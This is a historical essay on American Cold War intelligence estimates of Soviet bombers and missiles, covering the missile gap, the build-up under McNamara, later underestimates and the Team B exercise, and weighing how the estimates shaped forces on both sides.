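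In early 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that building a large missile force on the forecast schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of such an effort. Air Force officers answered that intelligence collection was missing the evidence. Some at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, believed the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

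Such a claim is hard to refute, because an empty site can mean that there are few missiles or that they are somewhere else. Only wide coverage of Soviet territory could settle the question, but U-2 flights over the country ended when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960.

### What the satellites found

Corona, the first American spy satellite, returned usable film in August 1960. According to Bird and Bird, that one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but by the summer of 1961 analysts had used them to identify two ICBM complexes and had found that many suspected areas had none. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, had reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

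The agencies also learned why there were so few missiles. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous amounts of support equipment and ran on super-cooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and waited for a smaller successor. American analysts had seen the SS-6 tests continue and assumed a large deployment would follow. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption the major flaw in the most important of the early 1960 estimates.

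Shortly before the September 1961 estimate, a memorandum in the State Department's published records called the figure of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. By then they had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely.

For their mid-1963 forecast, the analysts used a better method, reasoning from construction sites instead of factory floor space, though they were still guessing about complexes they had not found. Their high estimate of 125 launchers allowed for 25 already working, eight complexes under construction and four more due to start by the end of the year. With eight launchers in each complex, that makes 121. Their low estimate of 75 allowed for 10 working launchers and eight complexes, which makes 74. The Air Force still dissented. The actual number of launchers in mid-1963 was 91.

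Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to promote the idea of a missile gap, revealed the main finding in The Washington Post. He reported that the maximum estimate had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50.

### From "could" to "probably will"

The agencies changed what they were forecasting before they had any satellite photographs. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier figures described what the Soviet Union could theoretically build, while the new ones described what it probably would build. This was a fairer basis for comparison, because anyone who compares the most a rival could build with what their own side plans to build is likely to find a gap.

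Senators were suspicious. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing on 29 January by asking why the government had changed "the yardstick for measuring this threat". A year earlier Gates's predecessor as defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, but Gates now said there was no gap. Dulles repeatedly replied that the estimate reflected new evidence as well as a new method.

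The new figures were far too high, although the senators feared they were too low. In the foreword to the CIA's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), analysts wrote that its "critical feature" was their judgement of how large an ICBM force the Soviet Union wanted. Their probable figure of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the real number. They had stopped forecasting the most the Soviet Union could build, but they still wrongly assumed that its leaders wanted a large force quickly.

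In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed that estimates include both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Readers could then have seen how far the worst case exceeded the probable one.

### Weighing the causes

Missing evidence made both errors possible. When the true number is close to zero, there is also much more room to guess too high than too low, which explains part of the bias but not forecasts of 500.

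The large totals came from assumed production rates. In the February 1960 estimate, the range ran from the output of one factory to the output of two. Analysts had only rough estimates of Soviet factories' capacity and little evidence of their actual output.

Garthoff names worst-case assumptions and missing information as the main causes of the missile gap. Analysts thought that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying more insurance than necessary. They almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a reaction to American ones, or that their own estimates might change American policy and so increase the Soviet threat. Critics of today's AI assessments fear the same feedback loop.

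Air Force self-interest is a better explanation for why the agencies' estimates differed than for why they were all too high. The Air Force's forecasts were usually the highest, and a large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest forecasts. This pattern is consistent with self-interest in all three services, although the Army and Navy were nearer the truth. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and it also overestimated, still expecting in August 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 launchers by the following summer.

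At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan suggested that CIA analysts were slow to lower their figures because a low estimate cast doubt on the accepted view that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. A few dozen missiles were too few for such an attack. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the same event that Soviet records show that the leaders were not seeking that ability and feared an American attack.

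The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. In June 1959 Inlow and a CIA colleague accepted the claim of mass production as fact. But the forecast of 500 missiles was already more than a year old when Khrushchev announced mass production, so his claims helped sustain an existing error.

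The Gaither report gave the existing forecasts more influence. President Eisenhower had asked a committee for a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians from a Soviet attack. It delivered its secret report on 7 November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and the press was soon discussing it. The committee warned that Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. According to Kaplan, its members could not have known how weak the intelligence on Soviet missiles was.

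After 1958, analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, no longer received the national estimates and saw mainly the Air Force's figures. They tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union attacked with 250 or 150 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50, and even 150 was more than 37 times the actual Soviet force in mid-1961.

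Election politics spread the claim and made it harder to correct. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, had been Secretary of the Air Force, with Lanphier as his assistant. Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the claim, because he had ordered a review of how the bomber gap had disappeared and knew what the U-2 had photographed. But he kept the flights secret, even from Congress.

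Politics cannot explain the original error, since the secret forecasts of 1957 came three years before the election. There is also little sign that the January 1960 hearing pushed the CIA's figures up. The CIA's August forecasts, 150 for mid-1961 and 400 for mid-1963, fell within the ranges the intelligence agencies had agreed in February.

### Britain, with much the same evidence

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as their American counterparts, including data from American radars in Turkey. Comparing the two countries' forecasts therefore helps to separate the effect of missing evidence from the effects of assumptions and incentives.

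*Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) reports that the British expected the Soviet Union to have 200 long-range bombers by mid-1957 and 400 by mid-1958, while the Americans expected 350 and 600. The British forecast for 1958 was nearly three times Garthoff's maximum of 150 heavy bombers, and the American forecast was four times that maximum.

British officials suspected that "vested interests" in the United States were inflating the figures to win larger budgets. O'Daly suggests that the Royal Air Force had less need to do this because it was an established service with sole charge of Britain's nuclear weapons, while Strategic Air Command was new and under attack from the other American services.

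British forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were also more accurate than American ones. Since the two countries had such similar raw intelligence, the difference must have come largely from their assumptions about Soviet plans and production. But British forecasts of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the ones that could reach Britain, were poor for most of the period. O'Daly found that when the British government cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, it relied on intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

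The Americans did better on shorter-range missiles, at least by 1961. According to the State Department text, they estimated 250 to 300 medium-range launchers in June of that year, and new evidence in September left the figure essentially unchanged. But they had wrongly expected mobile units where the Soviet Union had built fixed sites. Weaker budget pressure may have helped the British avoid some exaggeration, but it did not make their assumptions reliable. An agency's success in estimating one weapon is therefore weak evidence that it will judge the next one correctly.

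## What the two gaps did to American and Soviet forces

By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave these totals in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). He estimated that 400 warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill over a third of its people and destroy half its industry. The American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200, a very large margin even allowing for weapons that failed or that a Soviet attack destroyed first. The bomber gap and the missile gap explain some of this margin, but less than the sequence of events suggests.

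### Bombers and missiles before 1961

The bomber gap had most of its effect in a few months of 1956. That spring the Eisenhower administration raised planned production of the B-52, the main American heavy bomber, from 17 aircraft a month to 20. In the summer Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than the president had asked for. The U-2 photographs that helped the White House refuse later requests came too late to affect either decision.

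The missile programmes had other origins. Atlas, the first American ICBM, became a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. As Wohlstetter recounts in *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), the rocket programme of the mid-1950s became feasible when officials drastically relaxed their accuracy requirements. The Navy began Polaris in 1956, and in early 1958 the Air Force won approval for Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that crews could launch quickly.

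Soviet successes in 1957 then led the American government to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time, by Bird and Bird's count. It is hard to tell how much the supposed gap contributed, because the Soviet Union really had tested an ICBM and launched a satellite, and an accurate estimate would also have justified some urgency. The inflated forecasts added the belief that the United States was about to be outnumbered. In fact, according to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the supposed gap, and Atlas entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM.

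| American decision | Part played by the published gap |
|---|---|
| Faster B-52 production, 1956 | Hastened it; the aircraft was already in production |
| Atlas made a priority, 1955 | None; the decision came first |
| More money for missiles after Sputnik, 1957–58 | Hastened it, together with real Soviet successes |
| Polaris speeded up, January 1961 | Hastened it |
| More Polaris and Minuteman, March 1961 | Justified it more than caused it |
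| Minuteman force fixed at 1,000, by the mid-1960s | No direct part; probably made a smaller number harder to defend |

### The build-up after the gap disappeared

According to Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), Kennedy ordered faster work on Polaris in January 1961 and again in March. The early decisions tripled the rate of Polaris construction and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman. A review from early 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, proposed adding about $2 billion to the next year's defence budget, just over half of it for strategic forces and continental air defence.

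By then the new administration's leaders doubted that the gap existed. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that they had decided in February or March 1961 that the idea of a gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". McNamara told reporters much the same at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House.

The dates help explain Kennedy's decisions. He gave the January order before McNamara and Gilpatric had finished checking the claim. By March they had reached their conclusion, but the intelligence agencies had not. The agencies' joint estimate was still far too high in June, and they did not cut it sharply until 21 September.

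The budget for fiscal year 1963 is a better test, because Kennedy decided on it after that cut. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 100 Minuteman missiles in hardened launchers for that year, although the Air Force had asked for 600. The *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* lists the rest of the package: 50 mobile Minuteman missiles, six Polaris submarines, 92 Skybolt missiles for launch from bombers, and 100 tanker aircraft.

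McNamara was refusing the Air Force's largest requests before the official estimate collapsed. He sent out a version of his plan on 29 August, and in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, protested that the reductions were unjustified. McNamara went on adding missiles after the estimate collapsed, so the change seems to have had little effect on his plans in either direction.

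The simplest explanation for the build-up is that Kennedy had told voters during the campaign that the country was falling behind, and he could hardly begin his presidency by doing nothing. This explains January 1961 well but later years poorly, since by then he could have announced that the gap had closed. Fear of another myth may have lasted longer. In a taped conversation played at the JFK Library, McNamara blamed the missile-gap myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" and said he would not give such people "any foundation for creating another myth".

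Bargaining with the armed services explains the final number better. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first talked of several thousand Minuteman missiles and then asked for 2,000. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000. The Air Force won over the labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, who had gone to the missile sites to settle strikes and came back urging Kennedy to overrule McNamara, but Kennedy ignored the advice. Gilpatric thought Air Force leaders were partly reacting to the Navy getting ahead of them with Polaris, a rivalry unrelated to Soviet numbers.

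Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a smaller force. In 1961 General Taylor told the president that the services thought the strategic programme too small and that "a number of your staff" thought it too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). Two years later the budget director, Kermit Gordon, used McNamara's own analysis to argue that the need for more than 950 Minuteman missiles was "questionable" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, 1963). The government built 1,000 anyway. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara had chosen "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

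Desmond Ball reached much the same view in the standard study of these decisions, *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press). He explained the size of the missile force mainly by politics inside the administration and with the services and Congress, rather than by a calculation of how many missiles the country needed. Bundy's and Gilpatric's recollections support him, although both men were looking back decades later, when many people had come to think the force excessive.

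Military doctrine also pushed the numbers up. In 1961 McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence", a small force meant only to threaten retaliation, because deterrence might fail and the president would then need to be able to strike military targets. But a force aimed at Soviet weapons has to grow whenever the Soviet Union adds weapons. Shapley describes how the services used the doctrine of targeting Soviet weapons to ask for more Minuteman missiles and a new bomber, the B-70. McNamara turned instead to "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a fixed share of Soviet society after absorbing a first strike. This goal allows a planner to stop at some number. He still wanted a wide margin, and in December 1962 he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement and "double it and buy it".

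McNamara wanted a large force because of doctrine, and he stopped at 1,000 because of bargaining. The missile gap probably mattered most at the start, when it made speed look urgent. It may also have mattered later, since Bundy's explanation depends on what Congress would accept, and legislators had spent three years hearing that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The documents do not show how much the gap influenced Congress, if at all.

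### What Gilpatric told the Soviet Union

In a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961, Gilpatric in effect told the public that the Soviet Union was weak. His central claim, excerpted in Time's *Our Real Strength*, was that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He mentioned 600 heavy bombers. According to Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, he also said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

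The administration had more important aims than correcting the record. Gilpatric said in 1986 that it wanted to convince Soviet leaders of American readiness over Berlin, where the two sides were in a crisis, and to persuade European allies to build up their conventional forces. Kennedy read the text in advance, Bundy wrote parts of it, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes.

Gilpatric's speech made public how few missiles Khrushchev had, so Khrushchev could no longer use imaginary ones to put pressure on the West. He learned almost nothing about missiles from the speech himself. He already knew the size of his own force, and he could find out what Americans believed because William Whalen, an army colonel on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, was spying for the Soviet Union and had access to the national estimates.

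Nine days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The test was not a reply to the speech, since Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 are a stronger candidate. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs but had plenty of shorter-range missiles. By October 1963, American analysts had identified about 675 launch positions for the shorter-range missiles, compared with 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The shorter-range missiles could fly 1,050 or 2,200 nautical miles, enough to reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. Soviet planners meant to install 40 launchers in Cuba.

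Sending missiles to Cuba was a quick way to reduce a real weakness. Khrushchev would have had that weakness even if Gilpatric had stayed silent, and American missile production was making it worse every month. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, a year after the United States had backed a failed landing at the Bay of Pigs. Gilpatric's speech may have made him act with more urgency by ending his bluff, but the main evidence for that is its timing, some seven months before he decided to send the missiles. The speech also listed the Polaris and Minuteman increases, so even a Soviet official who named it as a reason might have been reacting to those increases.

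### The Soviet ICBM build-up

By 1970 the Soviet Union had about 1,300 ICBM launchers and the United States had 1,054. American analysts found no new launch sites begun soon after Gilpatric's speech, though some might have been expected if the speech had set off this build-up. They had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes by October 1963, all begun before December 1961. Work had even stopped for a time in the summer and autumn of 1962, which the analysts attributed mainly to technical reasons. They saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, and judged it willing to tolerate inferiority "over a long period of time".

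The lack of new sites does not rule out a reaction. The same analysts called 1962 "a year of reappraisal" in which Soviet planners had apparently made important new decisions about ICBMs, and they expected a new, smaller missile to be ready in 1966 or 1967. Missiles take years to develop, so outsiders would have seen almost no sign in 1963 of a decision made in 1962. That decision could have been a response to the speech, the American build-up, failure in Cuba, or trouble with the existing missiles.

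The Cuban crisis gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want more weapons. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* reports that both governments partly accepted the view that American nuclear superiority had decided the outcome, and that this led to a new round of the arms race. In that case, the Soviet Union would have been responding to American weapons that had just proved useful in a confrontation, and its leaders would not have needed a published assessment to see their value.

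Soviet domestic decisions also mattered. Timothy Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records, says that in late 1959 Khrushchev chose to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. He put his military money into strategic missiles that would take years to develop, and bluffed to cover the delay. Some of the later growth therefore came from a plan made before Kennedy's build-up and Gilpatric's speech. The decision is also hard to reconcile with any theory that states react automatically to a rival's build-up. The Americans were spending heavily on missiles in 1959, and Khrushchev responded with boasts while accepting that he would be behind.

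Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980) links the drive for parity to the Communist Party congress of 1966 but notes earlier preparations. The congress probably confirmed a policy already under way, since American intelligence had forecast in 1965 that the Soviet Union would have more than 500 ICBM launchers by fiscal year 1968.

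American weapons probably gave Soviet leaders their main motive for approving the new missiles, while changes of leadership and the missiles' readiness largely determined the timing. There is much less evidence that American statements had a separate effect. Only internal Soviet papers on the decision could show whether those statements influenced it.

### McNamara's theory of action and reaction

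McNamara generalised from this history in his speech of 18 September 1967. The fullest extract is in Michael Krepon's essay *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). McNamara said that whatever either side intended, its build-up of nuclear forces would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Even "realistically potential actions" could trigger them. His theory therefore covers reactions to forecasts, because a planner who must buy weapons years ahead responds to what the rival might have by then.

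McNamara offered the American build-up as an example. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States built its force in case it did. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. His testimony is important because he recommended the force, but it is also convenient, because it attributes the excess to honest uncertainty and leaves out the haggling that Gilpatric and Bundy described.

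McNamara applied the theory to missile defence. He argued that if the United States built a heavy system, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out, according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He had made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, and the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Partly because of domestic pressure, McNamara then used the speech to announce a lighter system aimed at China, which his own argument seemed to warn against.

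Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who wanted the United States to compete harder, attacked the theory in 1974. His best point was that a government which overestimates a rival need not overreact, because it still has to decide whether a response is worth the cost. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence because he expected Soviet offensive forces to grow. In the 1950s, by contrast, Americans spent heavily on air defences partly because they underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have ICBMs.

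Wohlstetter also denied that there had been a race. He argued that a racing country should at least be increasing its forces and budgets, but on the main measures the American trend since the mid-1950s was downward. This is a fair objection to talk of an endless spiral, but it is less damaging to a claim about the early 1960s, when the number of American missiles rose very quickly. Total American spending could fall while the Soviet Union saw hundreds of new American launchers appear.

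American behaviour after 1965 doesn't fit either side neatly, because the United States responded to Soviet growth by planning many more warheads without adding launchers. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviet ICBM force would reach 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, rather than the expected 514 to 582. He still held Minuteman at 1,000 missiles, but he planned to put several separately aimed warheads on many missiles and to replace some Polaris missiles with the more powerful Poseidon.

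The word "necessarily" is therefore the weakest part of McNamara's theory. If every later increase counts as a reaction, however long the delay and whatever the weapon, no evidence could refute the theory. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, took a rival view, saying that the Soviet Union built up its forces whether the United States was building up or slowing down (quoted in Arms Control Wonk). The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which favours modernising American nuclear forces, still disputes the action-reaction account. But Brown's remark overstates Soviet behaviour in the early 1960s, since Khrushchev was content to stay behind for several years. Krepon's more modest view that the two sides always competed but did not always move in step fits the record better.

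### The four links in this case

Exaggerated assessments reached the American public, but mostly not as official reports. The case is therefore good evidence about public alarm, but weaker evidence about a report that a government publishes every year.

The alarm also led the United States to speed up its bomber programme in 1956 and its submarine programme in early 1961, and it did not reverse those decisions when the error was exposed. Nobody can say how many fewer missiles it would have built without the alarm, because the Air Force and the Navy were pressing for more, McNamara's doctrine supported building more, and Sputnik had frightened people who knew nothing of the intelligence estimates.

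Soviet leaders certainly noticed. Khrushchev worked to keep the Americans mistaken, and Whalen's spying meant he could have followed their estimates even if no newspaper had printed them. He could also see the new American missiles and submarines. It is therefore very hard to attribute anything the Soviet Union did next to the publication of the estimates.

The claim that American assessments caused the Soviet Union to build more weapons is the least secure. It depends on the alarm having hastened some American weapons, and on those weapons having given Soviet leaders a reason to catch up. Both steps are likely, but the size of the combined effect is unknown. Gilpatric's was the one public assessment that may have provoked Khrushchev directly, and it was broadly accurate and described the Soviet Union as weaker than Americans had feared.

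## Other Cold War assessments: underestimates, Team B and rival computing

In October 1964 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by the middle of 1970, but it had 1,371. The agencies had overestimated Soviet missiles during the missile gap, and then underestimated them for most of a decade.

### Forecasts that were too low

Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who attacked McNamara's theory of action and reaction, tested the common belief that American officials always overestimated the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, went through the defense secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers he could check by mid-1972. There were 51, all newly declassified. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly counted launchers already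 under construction.

Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The table compares them with the forces that the Soviet Union deployed.

| Weapon | Forecasts | High figure above the actual number | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number | Forecast growth, as a share of actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% | Not given |
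| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% | Not given |

The last column is the most revealing because, by the late 1960s, satellites had shown officials most of the launchers that would be working a few years later, so even a poor forecast of the total could come fairly close. When Wohlstetter looked only at launchers not yet started at the time of the forecast, he found that the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as officials had expected.

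Wohlstetter wanted larger American forces, but Garthoff, who had little sympathy for that cause, found the same error in the agencies' own estimates.

| Estimate made | For | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, which had expected far too many missiles in 1960, forecast only 600 to 900 for mid-1970, which was too low. Its institutional interests therefore did not always push its figures too high.

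The analysts misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. A few hundred well-protected missiles could deter an attack, so analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stop at about that number. In 1964 they wrote, with no agency dissenting, that they did not expect it to try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was already building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Wohlstetter thought the public embarrassment of the missile gap had also pushed officials to the opposite extreme.

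The agencies underestimated some weapons even during the missile gap. In 1960 they expected the Soviet force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles to level off at 250 launchers, but it reached 709. Wohlstetter calculated that for 1963 this error roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs. Americans had assumed that Soviet planners cared most about reaching the United States, but the planners gave priority to targets in Europe.

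### Objections to Wohlstetter's count

The 51 forecasts were not independent of one another, because officials made them year after year about the same few weapons, and many relied on the same assumption about Soviet aims. One mistaken belief could therefore produce dozens of low forecasts. The period matters too, because the secretary's statements began in 1962, just after the agencies had cut their inflated estimates. A count that started in 1955 would have included the bomber gap and the missile gap.

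Whether some forecasts were too low also depends on whose count of the Soviet force one uses. The earliest ICBM forecast that Wohlstetter plotted, from February 1962, was for 350 to 650 launchers by mid-1967. Wohlstetter counted 570 Soviet launchers at that later date, which is within the range, but Garthoff puts the number at nearly 700, which is above it.

The New York Review of Books published a blunter objection, that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the official "worst case" and that experts had usually overestimated it. This is wrong about the number of launchers in the 1960s. Deployment exceeded the high figure in 42 of Wohlstetter's 51 cases, and the secretary had said that his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. But the objection is stronger if "threat" means more than the number of launchers. The United States stopped adding launchers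 in 1967 and began putting several warheads on each missile. By 1980 it had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but more strategic warheads, 9,200 to 6,000.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official who favoured arms control, did not dispute the figures. His grandson recounts the exchange in Warnke (2019), *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. Paul Warnke compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill" and argued that a lead in nuclear weapons brought no usable advantage. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons and see whether the Soviet Union did the same. His argument was about how to respond to an estimate, and it would apply even if every estimate were accurate.

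Wohlstetter concluded only that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right. This refutes the claim that they always exaggerate, but it does not show that they usually underestimate.

### Team B

The low forecasts later caused alarm. As the number of Soviet missiles passed the predictions, critics of the CIA concluded that it had misunderstood Soviet aims, and some looked for evidence of a plan to win a nuclear war. In August 1975 the chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis" of the national estimates. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

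The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes what followed. Three outside groups received the same intelligence as the government's analysts. Two studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defence. The third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. His panel included Paul Nitze, who had long warned of Soviet strength, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official.

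Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers chose the team's members because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The members had twelve weeks or less to do the work. They mainly accused intelligence analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts, Team B argued, supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B wanted analysts to rely less on satellite photographs and test data and more on Soviet doctrine, which it believed showed that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

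The best-known example of Team B's reasoning concerns submarines. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, because Soviet forces could not find them in the open ocean. The Soviet Union was researching ways to detect them without sound, for instance by magnetism or by their wake. American intelligence had found no working system. Team B thought this absence was "difficult to understand" after so much research, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed a working system.

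Failing to find something cannot normally make it more likely to exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives even odds that such a system exists and thinks American intelligence would have a 60 percent chance of spotting it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that it exists falls from 50 to about 29 percent. If intelligence had no chance of spotting it, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

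Team B also had a better argument. Analysts had written that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for success within ten years, although they admitted they knew little about the research. The Navy also kept much of the relevant evidence to itself. Team B asked for a full review by neutral scientists and insisted that the probability of success was "not zero", which was a reasonable correction to an overconfident forecast.

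The table compares some of Team B's other judgements with what happened, mainly according to Garthoff.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | The programme would "continue apace" | None deployed |
| SS-20 intermediate-range missile | Crews could add a stage to make it an ICBM | None converted |
| Missile defence | Mobile parts could add up to a significant capability | No mobile system deployed |
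| Military spending | Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain it | Leaders had just slowed it, and did not speed it up for nine years |
| Period of danger | Possibly a peak between 1980 and 1983 | No direct military challenge to the West |

Several of these were statements about what the Soviet Union could do, so events could not strictly prove them wrong. The Backfire forecast was more definite and was more than double the real number. In every case in the table, Team B erred towards a larger threat.

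The dispute over the Backfire, a medium bomber, was about whether it was meant to attack the United States. Team B listed evidence against this, including few tanker aircraft and little refuelling practice, but pointed out that all the Backfires seen so far had refuelling probes and could reach America with help from tankers. This was a sound point about capability, but the Soviet Union eventually used the aircraft for missions closer to home.

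### What defenders say it corrected

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and with exposing faults that still affect American assessments, including mirror-imaging, political pressure, rivalry between agencies and judging each weapon in isolation. Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop made a similar case in 1978. Wallop recalled that analysts had wrongly predicted first that the Soviet Union would not match American missile numbers, and then that it would not go far beyond them. Moynihan saw nothing improper in choosing critics from one side. He wrote that for the same exercise in 1962, it would have made sense to appoint people who had doubted the missile gap.

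The charge of mirror-imaging was partly right, as the low missile forecasts show. Garthoff agrees that analysts projected American priorities onto Soviet planners, though he thinks the critics missed the best example, the forces aimed at Europe. But Team B's own forecasts did badly on accuracy, which Wallop argued matters most in judging an estimate.

The senators on the committee disagreed about the purpose of the Team B exercise. Gary Hart called it "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. The committee's majority found that the technical panels had been useful, but that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had determined its conclusions in advance. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. It did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

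Garthoff says the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates and that later changes came from new evidence. He had worked on CIA estimates and helped negotiate the first strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, so he was not a neutral judge. On Soviet intentions, however, a later study quoted by History News Network also concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons.

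The alarm of the late 1970s centred on a "window of vulnerability", a period in which accurate Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. The arms specialist Pavel Podvig examined it in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In some intelligence projections, the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. By Garthoff's figures, its entire strategic force, including submarines and bombers, had 10,700 warheads in 1990. In a summary on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBMs and that the window had never existed.

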